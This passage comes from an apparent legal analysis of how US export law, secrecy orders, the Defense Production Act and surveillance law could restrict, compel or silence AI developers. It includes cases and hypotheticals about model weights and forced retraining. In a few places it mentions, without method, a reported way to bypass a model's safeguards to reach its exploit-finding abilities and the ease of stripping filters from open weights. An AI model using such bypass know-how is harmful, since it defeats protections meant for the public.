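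Judge Robert Warren accepted that much of the information was already public. But he found that the article combined concepts nobody had published together before, and that it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He barred publication, reasoning that a mistake in the magazine's favor "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The government submitted some of its evidence in secret. The defense lawyers obtained clearances to read it, but Morland and the editors declined them, so they could not read it.

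The ban lasted about six months. On September 16, 1979, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that explained much of the same physics. The government dropped the case the next day, before an appeals court could rule. *The Progressive* is therefore weak precedent, since it is only one trial judge's preliminary order.

The case still matters for AI because Warren objected to Morland assembling scattered public facts into something useful, and a capable model can do that for anyone who asks. The government could argue that releasing weights that yield a bomb design on request discloses the design, just as handing over a locked cabinet with the design inside would. The developer could answer that the model is more like a physicist, who may be able to derive restricted data but does not disclose any by moving abroad. Which argument is better may depend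 on whether the model is repeating a design from its training data or working one out, and it can be hard to tell which.

The developer will also struggle to find out whether its model can produce restricted data. It cannot check the model's answers without knowing the correct ones, which are secret, and if it prompts the model until a working design comes out, it has created restricted data itself. Developers therefore need the government's help. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. A filter works while the model stays on the developer's servers, but users can remove it if the weights are open, so the act threatens open release far more than paid access.

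Developers are better off under the act than under export law in one respect, because the government has to persuade a judge before it gets an injunction. However, the judge would rely heavily on the only people allowed to know whether the design works.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions, but only after someone applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must order the applicant to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. Orders last a year and can be renewed. Violating one can lead to two years in prison and the loss of the patent. Roughly 6,000 orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2022, according to Patent Office figures released to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy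 research group.

An applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and can claim compensation from the agency that requested the order. If the applicant and the agency cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest. To win, the applicant must prove how much money the order cost them, which is difficult for a product that nobody was allowed to sell. The government can also claim the state secrets privilege over documents that would help prove the loss, as it did in *Clift*.

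Publicity has sometimes worked better. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received a secrecy order on an encryption device he had developed at his university. He and the university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within weeks.

The Invention Secrecy Act is poorly suited to suppressing weights. Developers generally protect weights by keeping them confidential, so the Patent Office has no application to act on. An application for a training method need not include the weights. A secrecy order on the method could still be an obstacle to releasing the weights if studying them would reveal the method. A developer worried about this can choose not to apply for a patent.

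### The rule on weights that BIS never enforced

Export law is the most likely route to secrecy, because it covers private technology and BIS can act without going to court. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first general control on weights. BIS described it in the official abstract as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says that companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still export closed weights without a license, except to countries under an arms embargo.

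The rule did not control open weights. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, even if the closed model was above the threshold. BIS was thus trying to prevent theft and diversion of weights that developers already wanted to keep private. Companies could still publish their weights, and each strong open release would have exempted more closed models.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the rule, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce it. Commerce argued that the release only described how it would use its discretion. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the press release was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

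The Bureau of Industry and Security's chip rental rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. No general export control written for model weights appears to remain.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

BIS had meanwhile shown it could act without a general rule. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The letter covered access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that another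 American company had warned officials about a way to bypass safeguards and access the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws.

Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and it does not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. At first the government released neither the letter nor its reasons, and the public learned of the letter from Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic said that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. Outsiders could not judge whether officials had better information. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which was already fighting its designation as a supply-chain risk.

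Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the export act on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both are open to question. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The letter also applied worldwide, although the regulation concerns particular countries.

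No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to cancel the directive. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* records that Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" for Mythos 5 on June 26 and that Commerce ended the directive on June 30. Legion's suit ended once access was restored, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm of Legion's lawyers.

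The directive lasted 18 days, but BIS can still use the theory behind it. The letter concerned access to models whose weights Anthropic keeps private. But if answering a foreigner's question over the internet is an export, giving that foreigner the weights is much more clearly an export.

### Can the government ban a publication?

The strongest legal objection to stopping an open release is that it censors speech in advance. Courts call this a prior restraint and distrust it more than punishment after publication, because the public never sees what the government suppressed.

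The leading case is *New York Times v. United States* (1971). The Nixon administration asked courts to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, six to three, because the government had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a ban only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

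Harm from open weights would be irreparable, but it is seldom certain or direct, since somebody else has to download the model and misuse it. In *The Progressive*, Judge Warren granted an injunction despite similar uncertainty, citing the size of the possible catastrophe and the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically allows injunctions. The administration had no such statute in the Pentagon Papers case, and several justices gave weight to its absence. The main disagreement is still whether a small chance of enormous harm can justify a ban, and the Supreme Court has never resolved it for technical information.

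Export licensing also lacks the safeguards that the Supreme Court required of licensing systems for speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Those safeguards are short deadlines, prompt court review, and a requirement that the censor go to court and carry the burden of proof. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a license before publishing the source code of an encryption program. The Ninth Circuit struck down the rules, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no court review. The exemption from court review that protects BIS against chip exporters therefore weakens its legal position when the export is speech. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government loosened the rules, and the rehearing never took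 place, so *Bernstein* is persuasive authority at most.

### Are weights speech?

None of this helps a developer if weights are not speech. Courts have so far ruled only on computer code, and they disagree. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit extended this protection to object code, the version that computers run, when programmers share it with each other. But it still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

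In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took a narrower view. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed residents. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that whoever claims protection must show that their particular use of it is expressive. The court considers the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. It rejected the comparison with musical scores in *Junger* because a score only expresses music. It reasoned that code isn't protected merely because it can communicate something, since robbing a bank also teaches people how to rob a bank. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were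 or how anyone used them.

Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August to take the case. The company argues that the Third Circuit should have considered what code does when deciding whether a regulation is justified, not when deciding whether the First Amendment applies at all. It also warns that a plaintiff with an unfamiliar technology would need expert-level technical detail just to start a case. A federal court in Florida has already adopted the Third Circuit's test. The Supreme Court has told New Jersey to respond, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026), written for a gun-rights site. That suggests some interest but does not mean the Court will hear the case.

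Weights fit these precedents badly. They are billions of numbers produced by a training process, not written by a person, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. Their usual purpose is to make a computer do something. The Third Circuit compared functional code to aeronautical charts, which convey information but are treated by courts as products. A judge could easily treat weights the same way.

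On the other side, researchers learn from weights. They study how models represent ideas, test them for hidden behavior, and publish altered versions for others to examine. This resembles the exchange between programmers that *Corley* protected. A developer can also argue that the weights reflect its choices about what the model should and shouldn't express. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a 2024 concurrence that an algorithm may simply implement "human beings' inherently expressive choice", although she was discussing how websites select posts.

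A developer that releases weights with a paper and training code so that scientists can study them probably has a decent claim that the weights are speech. The claim is weaker if the developer offers the same file so that businesses can run a cheap chatbot. Even a developer that establishes that its weights are speech could lose, because a court following *Junger* and *Corley* would apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would then need an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas and could not restrict much more speech than necessary. Preventing cyberattacks would be an important aim. The developer would have a better chance if it persuaded the court to treat the license requirement as a prior restraint.

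### Secrecy by agreement

The government may not need an order. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's newer post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

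The statement mentions no order and presents these choices as the companies' own. The companies have ordinary professional reasons for them, since security researchers often withhold the details of a flaw until people have had time to fix it. Anthropic was more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Those attacks did not affect any system in use. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, which is enough to explain why Anthropic was less open about them.

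Even so, the arrangement has the effect of a secrecy order without the parts that someone could challenge. No official had to find in writing that disclosure would cause harm, and the arrangement doesn't expire after a year. A bank that wants to know which systems to replace first has no decision to appeal, and neither does a cryptographer who doubts that the flaws are as limited as the companies say. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech for them. Officials may still use persuasion, so a plaintiff would need evidence of a threat, and the most likely witnesses are the two companies, which say they agree with the government.

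Outsiders cannot easily tell persuasion from pressure when both sides have reasons to present a united front. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the administration and the companies had coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. Six months earlier, Commerce had shown that it could make Anthropic switch off two models with one letter. Mayer Brown notes that on the day Lutnick partly relaxed the letter's restrictions, another developer announced that it would release its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. These events do not show that anyone threatened the companies in December, but the companies were negotiating with an agency whose power over their models no court had tested.

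Cryptographers have argued about such arrangements before. In 1981 a study group proposed that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the National Security Agency before publishing them. One member, Davida, whose device had been under the secrecy order three years earlier, dissented.

### A developer is told not to release its weights

A company in Denver with 60 employees has trained a model on public data with its investors' money. It plans to post the weights on a Monday, along with a paper on how the model finds errors in software. The Friday before, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends the company an is-informed letter requiring a license before it makes the weights available to any foreign person, including by posting them online. The letter cites an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service would use the weights, but gives no evidence.

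BIS is using export law because little else would work. Officials cannot classify the weights because they are not the government's information. Secrecy rules for nuclear weapons information don't help either, since the model contains nothing special on that subject. The company's only pending patent application covers its training method. A secrecy order on that application could delay publication of part of the paper, but probably not the release of the weights.

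The company's lawyers start with BIS's regulations, which exempt technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction. Posting something on a public website counts as publishing it. BIS answers that the weights were still private when the letter arrived, so the controls applied. The regulations do not clearly settle who is right, since posting is what ends the control. BIS has written exceptions to the exemption for some encryption software and for 3D-printed gun files but none for weights, which helps the company. But *Changji* suggests that even if BIS broke its own regulation, that may not be enough for *ultra vires* review.

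The export act offers a somewhat better argument. Its section on emerging technologies allows BIS to impose interim controls by letter, but requires public notice and comment as part of the process for identifying those technologies. If BIS relied on that section and never held a comment period for this kind of model, it skipped a required step. BIS can avoid the problem by relying on the military intelligence regulation alone.

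The company's remaining claim, under the First Amendment, is its best because the exemption from the APA does not clearly bar it. After the Third Circuit's ruling, the complaint should describe in detail who will study the weights and what they will learn. It might attach statements from university researchers who have examined earlier models. The company also asks for an emergency order allowing it to publish on schedule.

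The judge will probably refuse to allow the release, because a mistaken ban would delay the company by some months, while a mistaken release could not be undone. This reasoning is sensible in any one case, but it gives the government a temporary ban almost automatically. The ban in *The Progressive* lasted half a year, and an AI model can be out of date by then.

Meanwhile, BIS privately shows the judge a classified assessment. In it, analysts found that the model could discover a certain kind of flaw in the software that runs power stations, and concluded that no public model could. That conclusion is out of date, because a Chinese developer released an open model in the spring that finds the same flaws. The company could prove this in an afternoon if it knew which flaws to test for. Because it doesn't, it can only file a general comparison of the two models and hope the judge connects it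 with the assessment.

The company also has to keep paying its staff. After two months, BIS offers to withdraw the letter if the company sells access to screened customers and keeps the weights to itself. If the company accepts, the case ends without a ruling, as Legion's did. The company could refuse and argue that courts should decide disputes that are likely to recur and always end too soon for review, but its investors may not want to pay for more litigation to set a precedent.

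The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information, so the university researchers could sue on their own behalf. But they would know about the letter only if the company told them. If an official had instead telephoned the company and asked it to wait, and the company had agreed, the researchers would have seen a notice on its website that the release was delayed for further testing.

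## Orders that compel an AI developer to act and stay silent

Export controls and secrecy orders can stop a developer from releasing something. Other laws let the government make a company hand over information, open its systems to surveillance, or do work. The Defense Production Act can compel work, but it has no general rule against talking about that work. The strict secrecy requirements are in surveillance law, which can compel a company only to provide data or help collect it. To make a developer build something in secret, officials would have to combine the Defense Production Act with the classification rules, and no court appears to have ruled on that combination.

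### What the Defense Production Act can require

Congress passed the act in 1950 so that the military could get steel and tanks during the Korean War without waiting behind civilian buyers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes the powers in its Title I:

- **Priority.** A company must fill a government order ahead of its other orders. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 of these "rated orders" a year, nearly all of them routine. An AI developer short of chips might have to serve the military before its paying customers.
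- **Compelled acceptance.** The president can make a company accept and perform a contract if he finds it capable of doing so.
- **Allocation.** The president can direct where materials, services and facilities go, on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defense. Officials rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

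Presidents have delegated these powers to agencies. Officials use the first constantly, but the other two are largely untested. Willfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

A rated order is not normally secret. A manufacturer has to pass the rating on to its suppliers, so many people usually know about the order. The act also does not forbid a company from announcing that it has received one. Officials can make an order secret by putting its terms in a classified contract.

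Another part of the act, Title VII, lets the president demand reports, records and sworn testimony, and inspect a company's premises. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order that required AI developers to report when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. They had to describe the training, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the rule never took effect.

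The revocation ended the reporting requirement but left the power behind it in place. Rozenshtein notes that Biden's order makes it harder for a developer to argue that the act does not cover AI at all, although Republicans had called even the reporting requirement overreach.

Officials must keep the information they collect confidential if the president considers it confidential or the company asks them to, unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defense. An official who leaks it commits a crime. The rule protects trade secrets, but it could also prevent officials from telling the public about a report showing that a model in public use is dangerous. It does not appear to stop a developer from publishing its own test results.

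### Immunity, and the court review that survives

A company that obeys an order receives unusually broad protection. Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance", even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued over jets that arrived late because the manufacturer had put military work first during the Vietnam War. Officials had often requested this priority informally, and a federal appeals court held that the statute could excuse delays caused by those requests as well as by written orders.

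The protection does not require the government to reimburse a company's losses. Chemical companies that had made Agent Orange for the military settled with sick veterans for $180 million, and two of them asked the government to reimburse their shares. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled against them, reading section 707 as a defense against liability, not a promise of reimbursement. Courts have rarely had to decide how far that defense applies when someone is injured. If it does cover injuries, a person hurt by a model that the government forced a developer to supply might have no one to sue, since the government has its own immunities.

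The Defense Production Act also exempts its regulations from the APA, but much less completely than export control law does. The exemption covers the APA's procedures for making rules and holding hearings, and the act has its own 30-day comment period, which officials can waive in urgent cases. The exemption does not mention the APA's right to sue, so a developer could ask a judge to examine the evidence behind an order, which a company on the Entity List cannot do. The developer loses this option if the president signs the order personally, because the president is not an agency under the APA.

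### Is the act in force?

The act is in force until December 11, 2026. A clause in a stopgap spending law moved the act's expiry date from September 30 (Congressional Record, 2026). The spending law took effect when the president signed it on September 2 (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026).

Congress let the Defense Production Act lapse in the fall of 2025, then revived it. *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*, an alert from the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that a lapse does not affect contracts and other obligations entered into earlier. The act's immunity provision also stays in force during a lapse because the expiry clause exempts it.

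A pending House bill would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 and allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The limit may restrict less than it seems to, because presidents keep dozens of declared national emergencies in effect at once.

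### Can officials demand a model without limits?

Hegseth's February threat to use the act against Anthropic never became an order, so no court has decided what the act allows. Rozenshtein argues that the answer depends on whether officials want a developer to drop the use limits in its contract or to change the model itself.

If the government only wants a developer to drop its limits on how a model is used, it can argue that it is buying an existing product, because the model's weights and abilities stay the same and only the terms of sale change. The allocation power lets the president set conditions, which could include removing the developer's own conditions.

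A developer can argue that the limits are part of its service and that it sells no model without them. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but Commerce can override both grounds. Rozenshtein quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's view that neither side has "a slam dunk", and thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government.

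The developer could also cite the sentence in section 707 that forbids a company to impose different terms on priority orders than on comparable ordinary orders. Congress therefore seems to have expected the seller's ordinary terms to apply to the military's orders too. The government could reply that this sentence restrains sellers, not the president.

Forced retraining is harder to defend, because a model retrained to stop refusing requests looks like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, notes that some agencies believe they can make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. He argues that if Congress had meant to grant that power, it should have said so clearly. Courts have also grown skeptical of agencies that claim broad powers under vague statutes. The government's best textual argument is that the act defines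 "services" to include developing a critical technology item, which could describe retraining.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to have courts make Apple help unlock iPhones, in one case by writing new software. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests, concluding that Congress had chosen not to give courts that authority. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which explicitly allows some compulsion, but a judge might still hesitate to make a company build something that contradicts its own product.

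A developer could also claim that retraining violates the First Amendment by forcing it to express values it rejects. Secrecy would weaken this claim. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress require law schools to allow military recruiters on campus, partly because students would not think the schools agreed with everything the recruiters said. If a modified model runs only on a classified network, hardly anyone will know that the developer made it, let alone think it reflects the developer's views.

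A developer seems to have a good case against forced retraining and a less certain one against losing its contractual limits. Even a good case might not protect it in practice, because a company may give in to avoid a long fight. Baker observes that sometimes "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" without any order.

### Surveillance directives under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad, with compulsory help from American companies. Agencies do not need a warrant for each target. Instead, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification each year to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which consists of eleven federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice. The court meets in secret and reviews the categories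 of intelligence sought and the rules for choosing targets and handling data, but not the individual targets.

The two officials then send directives to companies. A company that receives one must immediately provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection, in a way that keeps the collection secret. The government pays for the help, and the company is immune from lawsuits over it.

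An AI company that stores users' conversations probably has to obey such a directive. Officials could use it to obtain the chats of a foreign engineer who asks a model about missile parts. They could not use it to demand model weights for military use, because its purpose is collecting communications. The answer is less clear for a developer that deletes chats immediately or encrypts them so that it cannot read them. Officials might argue that changing the system counts as "assistance". The developer could dispute that only in the surveillance court, and the public might not learn about the ruling for years.

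A company can ask that court to change or cancel a directive. A judge has five days to decide whether the petition is frivolous and, if it is not, normally 30 days to rule on it. The losing side can go to a special appeals court and then to the Supreme Court. A company that disobeys a court order can be held in contempt.

### A definition with a secret meaning

Directives can go only to an "electronic communication service provider". In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that one company did not fit the definition, and the special appeals court agreed in 2023. Neither court disclosed the company's name or service. According to press reports, the case involved a cloud computing data center.

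Congress responded in April 2024 by expanding the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. It excluded hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Read literally, the new definition covers almost any business that manages servers or maintains internet routers. It could cover a company that rents out chips for AI training and never sees its customers' messages.

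The Justice Department promised to apply the new definition only to the type of provider in the earlier case. But that type is classified, so companies and voters cannot tell what the promise covers. A later administration could also abandon it. The Senate intelligence committee approved a narrower definition later in 2024, but it did not become law that year.

This secrecy is defensible because foreign targets would have known to avoid the type of service if Congress had named it. But a data center operator cannot tell from the law whether it is covered, and may first find out when it receives a directive it cannot discuss.

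### Collection after the law's expiry

The 2024 law was due to expire in April 2026. Congress extended it for a few weeks and then let it lapse on June 12, but surveillance continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the surveillance court had approved a one-year certification in March, and that the law lets collection continue until the certification expires. Companies must therefore still obey directives, probably until March 2027.

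Some lawmakers worried that companies would use the lapse to challenge their directives and stop providing data in the meantime. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to ultimately fail. A company may have brought one without the public knowing.

The administration asked Congress in November to restore the law. Supporters wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, while opponents wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages in the collected data. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) argued that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program if the outgoing Congress did not act. Two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, nevertheless favored renewing the law before the new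 members arrived, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). As of November 18, it was unsettled whether the defense bill would include the renewal.

### Yahoo's secret challenge

Yahoo challenged an earlier version of this power. In November 2007 the government sent it directives under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that Section 702 later replaced. Yahoo refused to comply, arguing that the surveillance violated its users' Fourth Amendment rights because no judge had approved the individual targets. The government took Yahoo to the surveillance court, which in April 2008 ordered it to comply.

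Yahoo wanted to wait for its appeal before complying. The government asked the court to fine the company at least $250,000 a day and to double the fine every week. At that rate, Yahoo would have owed about $1.8 billion after ten weeks and nearly $7.2 billion after twelve, roughly its revenue for all of 2008. Yahoo began complying in May.

The special appeals court ruled against Yahoo that August. It let the company argue on behalf of its users, who could not argue for themselves because they did not know about the surveillance. But it held that foreign intelligence surveillance did not need a warrant and that the government's safeguards made this program reasonable.

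Yahoo's lawyers had clearances, but the government showed some of those safeguards only to the judges. The court still faulted Yahoo for presenting "no evidence of any actual harm". Yahoo could hardly have produced such evidence, because the government chose the targets and knew what it did with their messages. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit refused to make a similar demand of the company.

The court published a censored opinion in January 2009 that did not name Yahoo. The company could not confirm its role until 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about the program. About 1,500 pages of the case file became public in September 2014, revealing the threatened fines. For more than five years, Yahoo's users could not know that it had fought for them in court. Competitors considering a similar challenge could read the ruling but could not ask Yahoo how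 it had prepared its case.

Yahoo was a large company with specialist lawyers, and it still gave up within weeks of losing in the first court. Most AI developers would find it harder to hold out. A small company might never learn what arguments other companies had tried, although the surveillance court must now publish its important opinions as far as secrecy allows.

### National security letters

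The FBI can use a national security letter to demand records such as a customer's name, address and length of service from a communications company without going to court. An FBI official must certify that the records are relevant to an investigation of terrorism or spying. The FBI cannot use these letters to get the content of messages, so it could find out who is behind an AI account but not read that person's conversations.

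Most national security letters come with a nondisclosure order. The FBI may impose one if it certifies that disclosure could endanger national security or someone's life, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company may tell its lawyer and the employees whose help it needs, but not the customer.

The current rules grew out of the case of Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York. He received a national security letter from the FBI in 2004 and sued anonymously. The FBI dropped its demand for the records in 2006 but kept the nondisclosure order, and Merrill could not publish the full letter until November 2015. It showed that the FBI thought it could use such letters to get a person's complete web browsing history. Merrill was the only person in the case who objected to this reading of the law, and for eleven years he could not tell the public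 or Congress about it.

In Merrill's case, a federal appeals court held in 2008 that the government must start court review itself when a company objects, and must give good reasons for requiring silence. Congress wrote a version of this rule into law in 2015. A company that wants review now only has to tell the FBI. The government then has 30 days to ask a judge to approve the nondisclosure order, and it can support its request with evidence the company cannot read. The judge must approve the order if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of the harms listed in the law. The FBI must also reconsider an order after three years and when the investigation closes.

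The Ninth Circuit upheld this system in 2017, in a case brought by the internet company Cloudflare and the phone company CREDO. The court applied strict scrutiny, its most demanding test for restrictions on speech, and found that the system passed because each order targets a specific danger and a judge can review it. The companies had litigated for years without being allowed to say they were the plaintiffs.

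Nondisclosure rules also limit what companies can reveal about the number of demands they receive. Companies may publish totals only in ranges, such as 0 to 249 national security demands of all kinds in six months. Because the lowest range starts at zero, readers cannot tell whether a company reporting that range received any demands. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers and lost in the Ninth Circuit in 2023. The judges relied partly on a classified explanation that Twitter's lawyers could not see, and held that due process did not require the government to show it to them.

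### A confidential order for an unrestricted model

On December 9, 2026, two officials visit an AI developer in Seattle. The company sells a model to hospitals and, under a separate contract, to the Defense Department. That contract forbids using the model to choose targets without human approval. The officials bring a rated order under the Defense Production Act that gives the company 60 days to supply a version of its newest model with no use limits, retrained so that it no longer refuses to select targets. A classified annex describes the planned use, and the officials say the order's existence is classified too.

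**Who may know.** The company holds a facility clearance, so its chief executive and several managers can read the order. Directors without clearances cannot, although they are responsible for overseeing the company. Retraining might take 30 engineers, and only ten have clearances. The other 20 could do much of the work without being told its purpose. Nobody at the company's usual law firm has a clearance, and a lawyer from another firm needs the department's approval before reading the annex.

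The company can still say some things in public, because it owns the model and its general opposition to autonomous weapons is not classified, but it cannot mention the order.

A developer without a clearance would have more freedom. Officials could not lawfully show it a classified order unless its chief executive first signed a nondisclosure agreement, which she could refuse to do. If she refused, they could send an unclassified order, and she could make it public, as Anthropic did when it announced the Commerce Department's letter in June. The Seattle company gave up this option when it agreed to handle secrets, probably to win the contract it is now fighting over.

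Under the regulations, the company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject the order in writing, but the act expires two days after the visit unless Congress extends it. If the act lapses, the company can argue that it never entered into an obligation that could survive. The government would answer that the duty to accept arose when the order arrived. The statute does not clearly settle which position is correct.

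The secret surveillance court has no jurisdiction over Defense Production Act cases, so the company files its complaint under seal in an ordinary federal district court. Bullock expects that a company in this position would comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and ask for a temporary restraining order. The company needs the restraining order quickly, because once the department has the retrained weights on its own network, winning in court later may not get them back.

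In the Denver hypothetical, the judge had a reason to side with the government because releasing the weights would cause irreversible harm. When an order compels a developer to deliver its weights, the delivery is the irreversible harm, so the same reasoning favors the developer. But the government can tell the judge in private that a military operation depends on the model, and the developer won't be able to reply.

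**Which claims remain.** The company could still bring several:

- **The act does not cover retraining.** This is its best claim. It is mostly about the meaning of a statute, so the company can argue it fully without the annex. The claim gets weaker if the government shows the judge that the company had already built a similar model for a classified customer.
- **The order is unreasonable.** The company can point to competitors that already sell models without these limits. The department may say in the annex that none of them is good enough. Only the department knows how it tested them, and the judge would probably defer to it.
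- **Retraining is compelled speech.** The law is unsettled, and the model's secret use makes the claim harder.
- **The order is punishment for criticism.** Anthropic won a claim like this in California with public evidence of the motive. The Seattle company has only a classified annex and its memory of the meetings.
- **The secrecy is unlawful.** The recipient of a national security letter can force the government to justify its nondisclosure order to a judge. The Defense Production Act has no such procedure. The company would have to challenge the classification itself, and its managers have signed agreements that courts enforce strictly.

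If the judge blocks the retraining, the public may eventually see a censored opinion with the company's name removed. But if the company settles after a week, the case file may stay sealed.

Such an order binds the company, but its engineers are free to quit. An engineer who is fired for refusing to do the required work might sue, but the company would claim immunity for complying with the order. An employee who wants to challenge the order itself would have to show a personal injury, and disagreeing with the project is not enough. Cleared staff who suspect that the order is illegal can use official whistleblower channels. Uncleared engineers may not know that the order exists, because all they may see is an unusual training job.

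**Users.** A hospital's service might slow down because the company is using its chips for the military model. The hospital could sue for breach of contract. Section 707 gives the company a strong defense, but the company would have to reveal the order to raise it. The government could then invoke the state secrets privilege, and the hospital might lose without learning why.

Users who worry about surveillance have trouble challenging it in court because, unless they are prosecuted, they usually never find out whether the government collected their messages. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke to people abroad whom the government was likely to monitor. The Supreme Court dismissed their case, five to four, because they could not show that their own communications would certainly be collected. Criminal defendants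 have a better chance because the government must notify them when it uses Section 702 evidence against them. One of them, Agron Hasbajrami, persuaded a judge in New York that the FBI had needed a warrant to search the collected data for his messages, although she still let prosecutors use the evidence.

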